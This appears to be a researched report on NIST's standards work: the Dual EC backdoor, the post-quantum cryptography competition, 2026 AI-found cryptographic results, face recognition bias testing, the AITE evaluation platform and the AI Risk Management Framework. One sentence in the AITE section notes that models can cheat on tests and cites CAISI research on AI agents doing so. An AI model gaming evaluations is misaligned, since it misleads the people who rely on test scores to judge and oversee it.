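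In September 2013 The New York Times, The Guardian and ProPublica reported that the NSA had worked to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The Times linked the effort to the 2006 standard. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC and reopened the standard for comment. NIST removed the generator from its draft revision in April 2014 and from the final version in June 2015, almost eight years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

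No one outside the NSA has produced the number *d*, so the case against the agency rests on the documents, the design and the secrecy over the constants. Most cryptographers find this evidence sufficient. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) states as fact that the NSA inserted a backdoor.

The design also helped other attackers. In December 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed that someone had planted unauthorized code in its firewalls. Juniper had used Dual EC with its own value for the constant *Q*, and researchers found that the intruders had replaced it in 2012, which would have let them decrypt customers' traffic. They did not need the NSA's secret, because anyone who chooses *Q* can create a matching secret.

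### The 2014 review

After the Snowden reports, NIST asked its main advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to examine how the agency made cryptographic standards. The committee recruited seven outside experts, including Ron Rivest, who co-invented the RSA encryption method, and Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols. The committee published its report in July 2014.

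The reviewers accepted that NIST might keep asking the NSA for advice, since the agency employs many skilled cryptographers, but said NIST had to be able to assess that advice itself and reject it when necessary. They recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and work more closely with outside researchers. They also wanted it to ask for changes in the law if the duty to consult the NSA got in the way of good standards.

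NIST depended on the NSA largely because it was short of staff. In 2004, Kelsey knew enough to ask the right question, but NIST had few specialists in elliptic curves and deferred to the NSA, which had many. NIST also had no procedure that required anyone to answer him. More staff would have helped only if they had also been able to delay a standard until the NSA explained itself.

In March 2016, NIST adopted new procedures that called for fuller public records of how it develops standards and described its relationship with the NSA. NIST still had to consult the NSA and remained much smaller than it.

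### How the competition worked

NIST was already planning a competition for a larger task, choosing post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Most secure connections on the internet have relied on RSA or elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could break both. Nobody has built one, but an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, so data that must stay secret for decades needs protection early.

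In December 2016, NIST invited anyone in the world to submit designs for post-quantum cryptography. It had run public competitions before. After one that began in 1997, it chose a design by two Belgian researchers as the Advanced Encryption Standard.

| Stage | Date | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions close | November 2017 | 82, of which 69 met NIST's rules |
| Second round | January 2019 | 26 |
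| Third round | July 2020 | 15 |
| First choices | July 2022 | 4 chosen, 4 kept for further study |
| First standards | August 2024 | 3 |
| Backup for key agreement | March 2025 | 1 more chosen |

The submissions came from 25 countries. Each team had to publish its full design, working code and an estimate of how much computation an attack would take. Researchers posted attacks and objections on a public mailing list, and NIST held six public conferences between April 2018 and September 2025, according to its *Workshops and Timeline* (2017). After each round, NIST published its reasons for keeping or dropping candidates. The 2022 report had little more than a dozen authors.

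Outsiders did most of the breaking, and they began within days of NIST's publishing the candidates. Two of the most important breaks came much later:

- In February 2022 Ward Beullens, then at IBM's research laboratory in Zurich, published an attack on Rainbow, one of the finalists for digital signatures. It recovered a key at the lowest security level in a weekend on a laptop.
- In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, broke SIKE, a few weeks after NIST had kept it for further study. Their program took about an hour on a single processor core.

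NIST did not pay for this work. Academic cryptographers build careers on breaking well-known designs, and the competing teams had reason to look for flaws in one another's submissions. NIST's staff could also check an attack far more easily than discover one. For example, anyone could run the program that broke SIKE and see whether it produced the key.

A public contest would probably have stopped Dual EC. NIST would not have accepted an unexplained constant from a submitter, and rivals would have had good reason to ask about it.

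Outside reviewers choose what to study, so their scrutiny has gaps. SIKE was under review for almost five years before two people applied the mathematics that broke it. The process was also slow, taking seven years and eight months from the call for proposals to the first standards. NIST's staff still had to understand the attacks well enough to decide which ones mattered, then weigh security against speed and key size.

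Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who helped design several candidates, has challenged how NIST did that part. In 2023 he argued that NIST had overstated how hard it would be to attack the smallest version of Kyber, the design it chose for key agreement, by multiplying two figures that it should have added. NIST kept that version in the standard. Bernstein had an interest in rival designs, but the candidates and much of the analysis were public, so he could make a detailed case. NIST's discussions with the NSA were not public, and he sued to get records of them.

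### Who uses the new standards

*Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a project page from NIST's applied cybersecurity center (NCCoE), describes the three standards of August 2024 as serving two purposes. ML-KEM, based on Kyber, lets two computers agree on a key. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or published a piece of software.

Web browsers adopted ML-KEM quickly, though no law required it. Cloudflare, whose network handles a large share of web traffic, reported that post-quantum key agreement protected just under 2 percent of people's connections to it in March 2024 and over half by late October 2025. Google turned the feature on by default in Chrome in April 2024, and Apple did the same across its devices in September 2025. Most users got the protection without choosing it, much as most shops on Shopify got their password rules.

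It is less clear how much of this NIST caused. Google tested post-quantum encryption in Chrome in the summer of 2016, before NIST called for designs. In 2022 OpenSSH, a program administrators use to control servers remotely, made a post-quantum method its default, choosing a design NIST had passed over. But Chrome moved from a draft of Kyber to the final standard, ML-KEM, in 2024, and OpenSSH made ML-KEM its default in 2025. Companies already had a reason to act, and NIST gave them a common choice, which matters because both ends of a connection must use the same method.

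Cloudflare's figure counts only the link between a visitor and Cloudflare's network, and the site's own server may still use older encryption. The figure also covers only key agreement, not the signatures websites use to prove their identity. Websites were still using older signatures in October 2025, partly because an ML-DSA signature takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature.

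Government use depends much more on mandates. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, an executive order of June 22, 2026, set dates for the most sensitive civilian systems. The NSA separately sets the rules for national security systems.

| Requirement | Whom it binds | Date |
|---|---|---|
| New purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms | National security systems | January 1, 2027 |
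| Post-quantum key agreement | Civilian agencies' high-value and high-impact systems | December 31, 2030 |
| Post-quantum signatures | Civilian agencies' high-value and high-impact systems | December 31, 2031 |
| Compliance with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones | Some federal contractors, under a rule due for proposal by mid-December 2026 | December 31, 2030 |
| RSA and elliptic curves deprecated, then disallowed | Anyone bound by NIST's standards | After 2030, then after 2035 |

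The last row comes from NIST's own timetable, published in October in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). The deprecation covers every approved key size, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). The June order sets dates only for the high-value and high-impact systems, although some news reports described it as moving the deadline for the whole government to 2030.

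Federal agencies are not ready to replace quantum-vulnerable cryptography. The GAO reported in October that none of the 24 large agencies it reviewed had fully carried out three preparatory practices, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). The gaps included missing inventories of the encryption in use and too little expertise. NIST estimates that replacing this cryptography in all deployed technology could take 10 to 20 years.

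NIST's program for validating encryption products could also slow the move to post-quantum encryption. CyberScoop reported that the program tested its first post-quantum product only around the start of 2026, some 17 months after the standards came out. The June order gave NIST 180 days to speed up validation, subject to available funding, and to start moving some of its own systems to the new standards.

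Among private companies, Google has set a target of 2029 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). On December 2, 2026, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, said that they strongly supported moving to NIST's algorithms (Anthropic, 2026, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*). The statement contains no dates, so it is much weaker evidence of uptake than Cloudflare's traffic figures.

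### What AI found in 2026

In 2026 outside researchers began using AI models to check NIST's work. One entrant in NIST's further contest for signature designs was HAWK, a compact scheme based on lattices. On July 28 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview had found. CyberScoop reported that the attack halved HAWK's effective key strength. For the middle of HAWK's three sizes, the estimated number of operations needed for an attack fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, according to The Hacker News (2026). An attack of that size is still impractical, but making HAWK safe again would have meant doubling its keys and losing much of its appeal.

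The model worked for about 60 hours on HAWK, which had already passed two rounds of expert review. HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the public announcement, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum, though Anthropic had shown them the attack in June. As with Rainbow and SIKE, the flaw surfaced before NIST made the design a standard.

In 2000 NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves that became some of the world's most widely used. Each has the form *y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*, calculated with remainders after division by a large prime number. The constant *b* comes from a "seed," a long number that the NSA supplied without explanation. Cryptographers worried that the NSA had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness that only it knew about, and Dual EC made the worry more plausible. Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician involved, recalled that the seeds came from a joke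 phrase about giving him and a colleague a raise, but nobody could find a phrase that produced them.

In October Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported that the seeds came from an ordinary random number program started from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographic engineer who had offered a bounty for the answer, verified the result. The finding makes a backdoor much less likely, because a clock that counts seconds gives only about 32 million starting points a year, far fewer than a free choice of seed would. However, Owen's *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (2026) notes that one seed remains unexplained and that nobody knows why the program's users skipped some suitable candidates.

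Valsorda now recommends NIST's curves over their main rivals, and they appear to have been sound all along. Cook notes, however, that years of suspicion held back their adoption. If in 2000 NIST had required a reproducible account of how the seeds were chosen, that suspicion would never have arisen.

### The lattice results

On November 30 Anthropic published results about lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, the encryption hides a message by moving slightly away from a grid point, and finding the way back without the key appears to be very hard. Both standards use grids with a repeating algebraic pattern, which keeps keys small. Cryptographers call these structured lattices and had long wondered whether attackers could exploit the pattern.

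Anthropic's unreleased Claude models found a way to do so on a quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, had formed days earlier to assess such discoveries. Several members had seen the results since November 16. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the computation required for the attack grows roughly as *n* to the power log *n*, where *n* is the size of each repeating block. Ignoring constants, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise it from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, compared with a rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² for an attack that scaled as 2ⁿ.

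The constants in its running time are enormous, though, and at the sizes people use, the new attack is far slower than older ones. The panel estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack also gains its advantage as *n* grows, while both standards keep *n* fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks.

The panel nevertheless expected the attack to improve. It advised organizations to continue the transition, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources. It also advised them to use the strongest version they could and to combine designs that rest on different mathematics. Chrome already does this by pairing ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, so an attacker would have to break both. The NSA does not require such pairing for national security systems.

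Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating pattern, and some of its other results strengthened the case for them. FrodoKEM, a candidate that uses unstructured lattices, reached the third round, but NIST dropped it in 2022 because it was slower than Kyber and sent more than ten times as much data. Germany's information security agency continued to recommend it. NIST's choice was reasonable for everyday web traffic, but it left both main standards dependent on the same kind of mathematics. SLH-DSA does not use lattices, and neither does HQC, the backup for key agreement that NIST chose in 2025.

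Two days after Anthropic published its research, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use." The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not say which systems were affected. It was not clear at the time whether the warning referred to Anthropic's research. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning "quite rare" in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

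The NSA may have good reason to withhold details until people can fix their systems. But outsiders cannot test its warning as they could test Anthropic's papers, and after Dual EC some will hesitate to trust the warning. The NSA's advice is easier to accept because it points to standards that people outside the agency have spent years trying to break.

NIST (2026) said in a December 3 statement that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their transition, beginning with high-risk systems, and called on cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections now that AI gives them better tools for analysis.

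The review panel wants NIST to make standards from a wider range of designs, including less efficient ones. The competition shows that outsiders will submit candidate designs and try to break them, but NIST's own staff must still compare the designs, write the standards and validate the products. The laboratory responsible for that work lost nearly a quarter of its people in a year. One of the five people who wrote the October transition report had left NIST before it came out. When NIST chose HQC in March 2025, it expected to need about two years to turn that one design into a final standard.

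## NIST's tests of face recognition

NIST tests face recognition software itself, whereas in its cryptography competition it relied on outsiders to find the flaws. It runs companies' software on photographs the companies have never seen and publishes the error rates under each company's name. These are among NIST's oldest tests of AI. According to NIST, the series began with a program called FERET in the 1990s and continued with tests in 2000, 2002, 2006, 2010 and 2013. Since 2017 the tests have run continuously, and developers can send in new software every few months.

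NIST tests face recognition products but does not advise agencies such as police departments on whether to use the technology, which product to buy or how many errors to accept. In *Face Recognition*, a June 2026 talk, NIST's Patrick Grother, who has worked on the tests for many years, described them as neither certification nor procurement.

### How the test works

A developer sends NIST a compiled program that fits a standard interface. NIST runs it on its own computers without seeing how it works, so the developer can protect its trade secrets without NIST having to share its photos. The main photo collection for a 2019 test of database searches held 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people, according to NIST. Developers pay nothing, but they must let NIST publish the results.

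Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. The user sets a threshold, and the software treats two photos as showing the same person if their score reaches it. A false match occurs when photos of two different people reach the threshold. A false non-match, or miss, occurs when two photos of the same person score below it.

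Suppose a tester has ten pairs of photos. Five pairs show the same person in both photos, and they score 95, 90, 84, 70 and 55. The other five pairs show two different people, and they score 75, 60, 40, 30 and 10.

| Threshold | Same-person pairs missed | Different-person pairs falsely matched |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 65 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 80 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Raising the threshold prevents false matches but causes more misses. Better software separates the two sets of scores more widely, which reduces both errors.

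Real thresholds are much stricter. In March 2026 an algorithm from the company Iris ID ranked 112th among more than 350 in a test on border photos. At a threshold that allowed one false match per million pairs of photos of different people, it missed about 1.1 percent of pairs showing the same person, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

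Searching a database is harder than comparing two photos because the software has to reject everyone except the right person. At one false match per million comparisons, a search for someone missing from a database of 12 million people would return about 12 false matches, if the software made each comparison separately.

### The 2019 study of demographic differences

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, measured how errors differed by sex, age, and race or country of birth. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos were US mugshots, immigration application photos, visa photos and pictures taken at border crossings. Only the mugshots had race labels, so for the other photos the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute, choosing 24 countries with little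 long-distance immigration.

They applied the same threshold to everyone, as most working systems do. Many academic studies had instead compared misses at a fixed false match rate, which hides differences in false matches. The main results were:

- False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.
- On the application photos, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among eastern Europeans.
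- On the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates, and African Americans and Asians also had elevated rates.
- Women had two to five times as many false matches as men. Children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults.
- Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces.

The Chinese results suggest that training data is part of the cause, although the study did not test causes. The gap was avoidable in at least some products, since a few developers, including the French company Idemia, supplied search software with no detectable difference in false matches.

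Image quality mattered more for misses. Black people had the lowest miss rates on mugshots, which police take with standardized equipment. On lower-quality photos taken at border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher miss rates than others.

The industry responds that the ratio between two groups' error rates can be large even when both rates are very small. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* also points out that NIST tests any algorithm a developer submits, and that buyers are less likely to encounter the weakest ones. The argument about small rates is fair for a phone that compares its owner's face with one stored template. But in a search of millions of faces, a tiny error rate can still produce many false matches, and a group with a rate 50 times higher will get far more of them.

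### What later rounds found

Between 2014 and 2018, face recognition software became 20 times better at finding the right person in a database, according to NIST. In his 2026 talk, Grother described searching for his own 2004 portrait in a database of 12 million other people. Recent algorithms ranked it first even when the search photo, taken ten years later, showed him in profile. He said searches with a leading algorithm will succeed if the person is in the database, the stored photo is not too old and the new one is reasonably clear, except in cases such as twins.

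Differences between groups have shrunk less clearly. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported in 2022 that bias had decreased but that NIST found it hard to measure by how much. In his talk, Grother gave the example of an algorithm from the Slovak company Innovatrics that is among the most accurate NIST tests. It falsely matched two Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two Ghanaian men of the same age about once in 1,550. At that threshold, searching a million faces from the same group would give about 42 false matches for a Pole and 645 for a Ghanaian.

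The gaps can be larger in database searches. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives an example in which East Asian women set off false alarms about 200 times as often as eastern European women. In another, West African women did so about 19 times as often. In a third, no group's rate was more than three times that of eastern European women, so buyers can reduce the problem by choosing carefully.

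The makeup of the test database affects these gaps. It held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 eastern European women and 10,675 West African women, and a person is more likely to be falsely matched when more people like her are enrolled. If false matches rise in proportion to a group's size, equal numbers would cut the 200-fold gap to about 60-fold and raise the 19-fold gap to about 50-fold. NIST warns that the table is useful for comparing algorithms but does not predict error rates in other databases.

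The summary tables in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which cover comparisons of two photos, date from March 5, 2025, but NIST was still updating the accuracy rankings a year later.

### Who uses the scores

Many developers have taken part voluntarily. By March 2023, 267 vendors had submitted 728 algorithms to the two-photo test, according to Neurotechnology, a Lithuanian vendor that advertised its place in the top 3 percent. ROC (2025) called itself the leading American vendor in the test, and IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in August. Vendors evidently believe that customers care about the rankings. The advertisements also overstate how well the rankings identify the best products, because NIST publishes results for many kinds of photo and several companies can each lead in at least one.

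The tests influence what developers try to improve. Grother and colleagues acknowledged that participating developers had a prime incentive to reduce misses, and planned to report results in a way that rewarded equal false match rates. The newer demographic tables list each algorithm's best and worst groups and the ratio between them.

Government buyers also cite the scores. Customs and Border Protection, which compares travelers' faces with their passport and visa photos, uses software from the Japanese company NEC. When House members asked about bias in February 2020, an agency official defended the software by citing NIST's favorable results for NEC, though the agency may have chosen it for other reasons.

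A 2022 Virginia statute allows police to use face recognition software only if NIST has evaluated it. The software must have scored at least 98 percent true positives on at least one relevant NIST dataset and shown minimal variation in performance across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender. Because the statute incorporates NIST's test by reference, vendors must take part in the test if they want to sell this software to Virginia's police.

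The law's minimum true positive rate is a weak safeguard against wrongful arrests. The rate measures how rarely the software misses the right person, but not how often it picks the wrong one, which is where the 2019 study found the largest differences. Lowering the score threshold would raise the true positive rate while producing more false matches. The requirement of minimal variation could cover false matches, but the statute gives no number for it. Virginia's lawmakers added a more useful protection by barring police from using a match to establish probable cause for a warrant.

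### Police photos and human reviewers

An algorithm that scores well on NIST's photos may not do as well on images from a store's security camera. The 2019 demographic study used no surveillance video or images from the internet. NIST (2020) cautioned that the low error rates it reported for searches came mostly from excellent mugshots taken with an attendant present.

Poor images usually cause misses, but they can also cause false matches. Grother showed a face only 32 by 24 pixels in size that received a high similarity score against a different person. Two outside studies examined what happens to differences between groups:

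- *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) used computer-generated faces. Black people, especially Black women, tended to have more false matches. That gap narrowed as the images got worse, while the gap in misses widened.
- *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) tested seven openly available systems. The group with the most false matches had 2.8 to 3.6 times as many as the group with the fewest on ordinary photos, and 3.2 to 3.9 times at the quality of security cameras.

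The studies differ on whether poor images narrow the gap in false matches, but both found that it remained. The second also found that using a single scale to convert scores into strength of evidence, as a forensic examiner might in court, overstated the case against Indian and Black people and understated it against white people.

In a typical police search, the software applies no threshold and returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, even when the person in the picture is not in the database. A human reviewer then decides whether any of them is right. Grother and colleagues noted that people vary in their ability to do this and often do it poorly, but they did not test reviewers. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports that reviewers' success in catching false matches depends on the algorithm and how its owner configures it, so NIST's measurements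 of the software alone cannot predict how well the software and reviewers will work together.

The arrest of Robert Williams shows how these weaknesses combine. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed. State police had run a still from a shop's security video through face recognition software, which returned Williams's driver's license photo. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked him out of a photo lineup. The search system included components from NEC and Rank One Computing, now called ROC, and both companies had submitted algorithms to NIST's 2019 study. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit paid $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based on a face search alone. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), which concerns searches for people who may not be in the database, cites his case.

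By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests after face recognition searches. The total is unknown because police often do not disclose that they used the software. Police departments may run older versions than those in NIST's rankings, so a vendor's current score may not show how accurate a department's system is.

### Why a small team was credible

Three people wrote the 2019 study, which tested software from 99 developers. They did not need to understand how the software worked, because they only had to compare its answers with records of who was in each photo. Government agencies had already collected the photos and records for other purposes. The records contain some errors, such as one person listed under two identities, but people rarely disagree about what a correct answer would be.

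NIST kept its test photos sealed so that developers could not train their software on them. Repeated rounds of testing let developers correct mistakes and showed whether improvements lasted. Because NIST sold no competing product and published poor results alongside good ones, vendors had little reason to suspect favoritism.

Because NIST keeps its photos secret, outsiders cannot rerun its tests, but several have repeated the measurement on other photos. The 2019 report cites earlier studies by university and Homeland Security researchers that found similar differences in false matches, and the 2026 study found the fewest false matches for white faces on two sets of real photos. NIST can also measure unequal treatment in face recognition, whereas its AI Risk Management Framework addresses fairness only in general terms.

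### Extending the method to general-purpose AI

In July 2026, NIST launched a platform that uses much of the same method for general-purpose models. NIST (2026) plans for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) to run models on sealed data and publish their scores by name. Companies and researchers can submit models, while others can contribute a dataset and a task. It opened with three tests, which NIST's *AITE Overview* and NIST's *AITE Test Results* describe:

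| Test | What the model must do | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | Judge whether an image of electrical measurements shows one dot, two or none | 641 | Distance from experts' labels |
| Human genome | Judge whether a list of genetic variants is correct, using an image of that part of the genome | 10,000 | Average of two error rates |
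| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Weighted sum of two error rates |

Each question has a short answer that NIST can mark, as in face recognition. Keeping the test data secret is even more useful with general-purpose models, because developers train them on much of the public internet, which includes answers to public tests.

Scores for general-purpose models will be harder to interpret than scores for face recognition. Deciding whether two photos show the same person is close to what a border gate does every day. A general-purpose model may write software, answer medical questions or carry out a long series of tasks, and its skill at reading diagrams of quantum dots is little evidence of how well it does any of these. NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar results on new data and tasks, but it hopes that some generalization will be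 possible once it has many more tests.

NIST ultimately wants hundreds of tests, and each one needs private data and experts to label it. NIST will therefore depend on outside contributors, some of whom may build or sell the models being tested. Experts may also disagree about the best answer in open-ended work such as giving advice, and NIST would need a defensible way to settle those disagreements before it could publish a ranking.

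Keeping the questions secret may also be difficult. Face recognition developers give NIST a copy of their software, but companies rarely hand over copies of their most advanced general-purpose models. If NIST sent its questions to a company's servers, it would have to replace them often or trust the company not to keep them. Models can also cheat on tests, and CAISI, which tests advanced models, has published research on AI agents that do so.

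AITE launched with results from one model, which NIST listed only as "Example Model 1." The evaluation period began in August, after the staff losses at the laboratory that runs AITE. NIST has planned four phases of growth but has set no dates, saying the timing will depend on its capacity and on how many outsiders take part.

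## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is NIST's general guide to identifying and reducing the harm that AI systems can cause. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023, borrowing the structure of its Cybersecurity Framework, and added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. Unlike NIST's face recognition tests, the AI RMF produces no scores. Each organization decides how to measure its own systems and how much risk to accept.

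### From the statute to version 1.0

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, part of a defense bill that became law on January 1, 2021. NIST had two years to develop "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" with public and private partners, and it must update the framework periodically. The framework must include common definitions of terms such as explainability, safety, fairness and bias, along with case studies. It may not require anyone to use particular products.

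| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | NIST asks the public for information |
| October 2021 | First workshop |
| December 2021 | Concept paper |
| March 2022 | First draft and second workshop |
| August 2022 | Second draft, with part of a companion playbook |
| October 2022 | Third workshop |
| January 26, 2023 | Version 1.0 and the playbook |
| July 26, 2024 | Generative AI profile |

*NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) gives the early dates, and FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft* (2022) gives those for the second draft's comment period. NIST finished the framework 25 days after the deadline. NIST says it received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organizations in 18 months. At the launch, Laurie Locascio, then the agency's director, called the process "consensus driven, open, and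 transparent," MeriTalk reported.

The record supports her on openness, since NIST published the drafts and the comments on them. But agreement among commenters is weak evidence that the advice works. As with the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST did not test whether the practices it collected made anyone safer. Version 1.0 also lacks the case studies the law requires. NIST instead links to examples of use on a separate website.

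NIST's budget does not show how many people work on the framework or what it costs. The closest figures cover NIST's whole AI program, including CAISI. For fiscal 2025, Congress had authorized up to $93.7 million for NIST's AI standards work, but the whole program received $51.0 million.

The entire increase requested for fiscal 2027 would go to CAISI, whose budget would rise from $11 million to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal. The rest of the AI program, which includes the framework, would stay at about $45 million.

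### The four functions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides the work into four functions. They contain 72 outcomes, which NIST calls subcategories.

| Function | What the organization does | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility and keeps a list of its AI systems | 19 |
| Map | Describes a system's purpose, its users and the harm it could do | 18 |
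| Measure | Tests for those harms and tracks them over time | 22 |
| Manage | Ranks the risks, responds to them and monitors the system in use | 13 |

NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely a harmful event is and how bad it would be. Suppose an employer wants to buy software that screens job applications. Under the framework's Govern function, it makes an executive responsible for the software and writes a policy on AI products from outside suppliers. Under Map, it records what the software is for, whom it could harm, how staff will oversee it and how much risk the company will tolerate. It should then know enough to decide whether to buy the software.

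An organization that decides to go ahead with AI software tests it under the framework's Measure function, in conditions close to those of real use. The tests cover accuracy, security and privacy, among other things. Under the Manage function, the organization compares the results with its risk tolerance and responds to each serious risk by reducing it, transferring it to someone else, avoiding it or accepting it. It also needs a way to switch off the software if the software does not work as intended.

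The framework describes seven qualities of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair. These qualities can conflict, and the organization has to decide which to favor. NIST notes, for example, that techniques for protecting privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse, which can affect fairness.

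NIST also says that organizations may choose among the framework's categories and outcomes according to their resources and that its list of actions is not a checklist or a fixed sequence.

### What a company must decide about bias

One outcome, Measure 2.11, concerns discrimination. An organization achieves it when fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented." This refers to the concerns the organization identified under Map, so an organization that overlooked a possible bias there may never test for it.

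The AI RMF Playbook, NIST's companion website of more detailed suggested actions, recommends identifying the groups that a system might harm, measuring the harm, looking for its causes and deciding what to do if the differences between groups are too large. It lists several standard ways to measure fairness, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

The employer from the earlier example could test the software on 400 past applications, 200 from each of two groups. It already knows which applicants were qualified.

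| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 50 |
| Qualified applicants the software passed | 80 (80%) | 40 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants | 100 | 150 |
| Unqualified applicants the software passed | 10 (10%) | 15 (10%) |
| All applicants the software passed | 90 of 200 (45%) | 55 of 200 (27.5%) |
| Share of those passed who were qualified | 89% | 73% |

The software meets a standard called equalized odds, because qualified applicants have the same chance of passing in both groups, and unqualified applicants also have the same chance in both groups. It fails demographic parity, which requires it to pass the same share of each group, because group B's rate is 61 percent of group A's. Federal hiring guidelines issued in 1978 treated a rate below 80 percent of the highest group's as a sign of possible discrimination.

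The last row shows a third difference, which is that people the software passes from group B are less likely to be qualified. A 2017 paper by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, included in the Playbook's reading list, shows why such differences are hard to remove. If the groups have different shares of qualified people, a test that makes mistakes cannot equalize both its error rates and the share of people it passes who are qualified. The employer must therefore decide which kind of fairness matters most, a question that better engineering cannot settle.

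The company also has to decide who counts as "qualified." If it relies on past managers' ratings and those managers were biased, the table won't show the bias.

The framework leaves most of the other decisions to the company as well:

| Question | NIST's guidance | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups to compare? | Consider overlapping and small groups, and consult those affected | The list of groups |
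| Which measure to use? | Names several, and suggests adding measures for the specific use | The choice |
| How large a difference is acceptable? | Follow the law, company policy and ethical standards | The number, unless a law sets it |
| Who checks the result? | Experts who did not build the system, outside assessors, or both | Whether anyone outside the company looks |
| What happens if the difference is too large? | Decide on a response in advance | The response, which may be to accept the risk |

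A company could therefore find the gap of 17.5 percentage points in the example, document it, accept it and truthfully report that it had achieved Measure 2.11. Another could choose its fairness metric after seeing the results and report only equalized odds. NIST asks organizations to document their metrics and test data, which would help an auditor with access to the documents, but it does not ask them to publish the results.

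### The argument over metrics and thresholds

The framework sets no thresholds, as critics point out. A buyer cannot learn from it whether a product is safe or fair enough, and two companies with very different standards can both claim to follow it. Critics also object that it names no metrics, which is only partly right, since the Playbook lists at least seven for fairness alone.

NIST replies that there is no agreement on "robust and verifiable measurement methods" for AI risks across different uses, and that organizations can game metrics or use them for purposes they do not suit. It also argues that the acceptable level of risk depends on the use and on the law, and it tells organizations to follow any existing limits in their industry. It concedes that where nobody can settle the right level of risk, a risk management framework may not yet be of much use.

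The hiring example supports NIST's decision not to set a universal threshold. An 80 percent rule may make sense for job applications, where every group should have a fair chance, but it would be strange to apply it to software that diagnoses a disease more common in one group. NIST's password scores, which were precise but based on very little evidence, are another reason to be cautious about setting such a threshold.

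But because NIST's password scores were numerical, outsiders could show that they were wrong. Measure 2.11 can't be tested this way because it doesn't predict what will happen to an organization that follows it. The framework therefore avoids embarrassing errors, but its users lose one of the best ways to judge whether it works.

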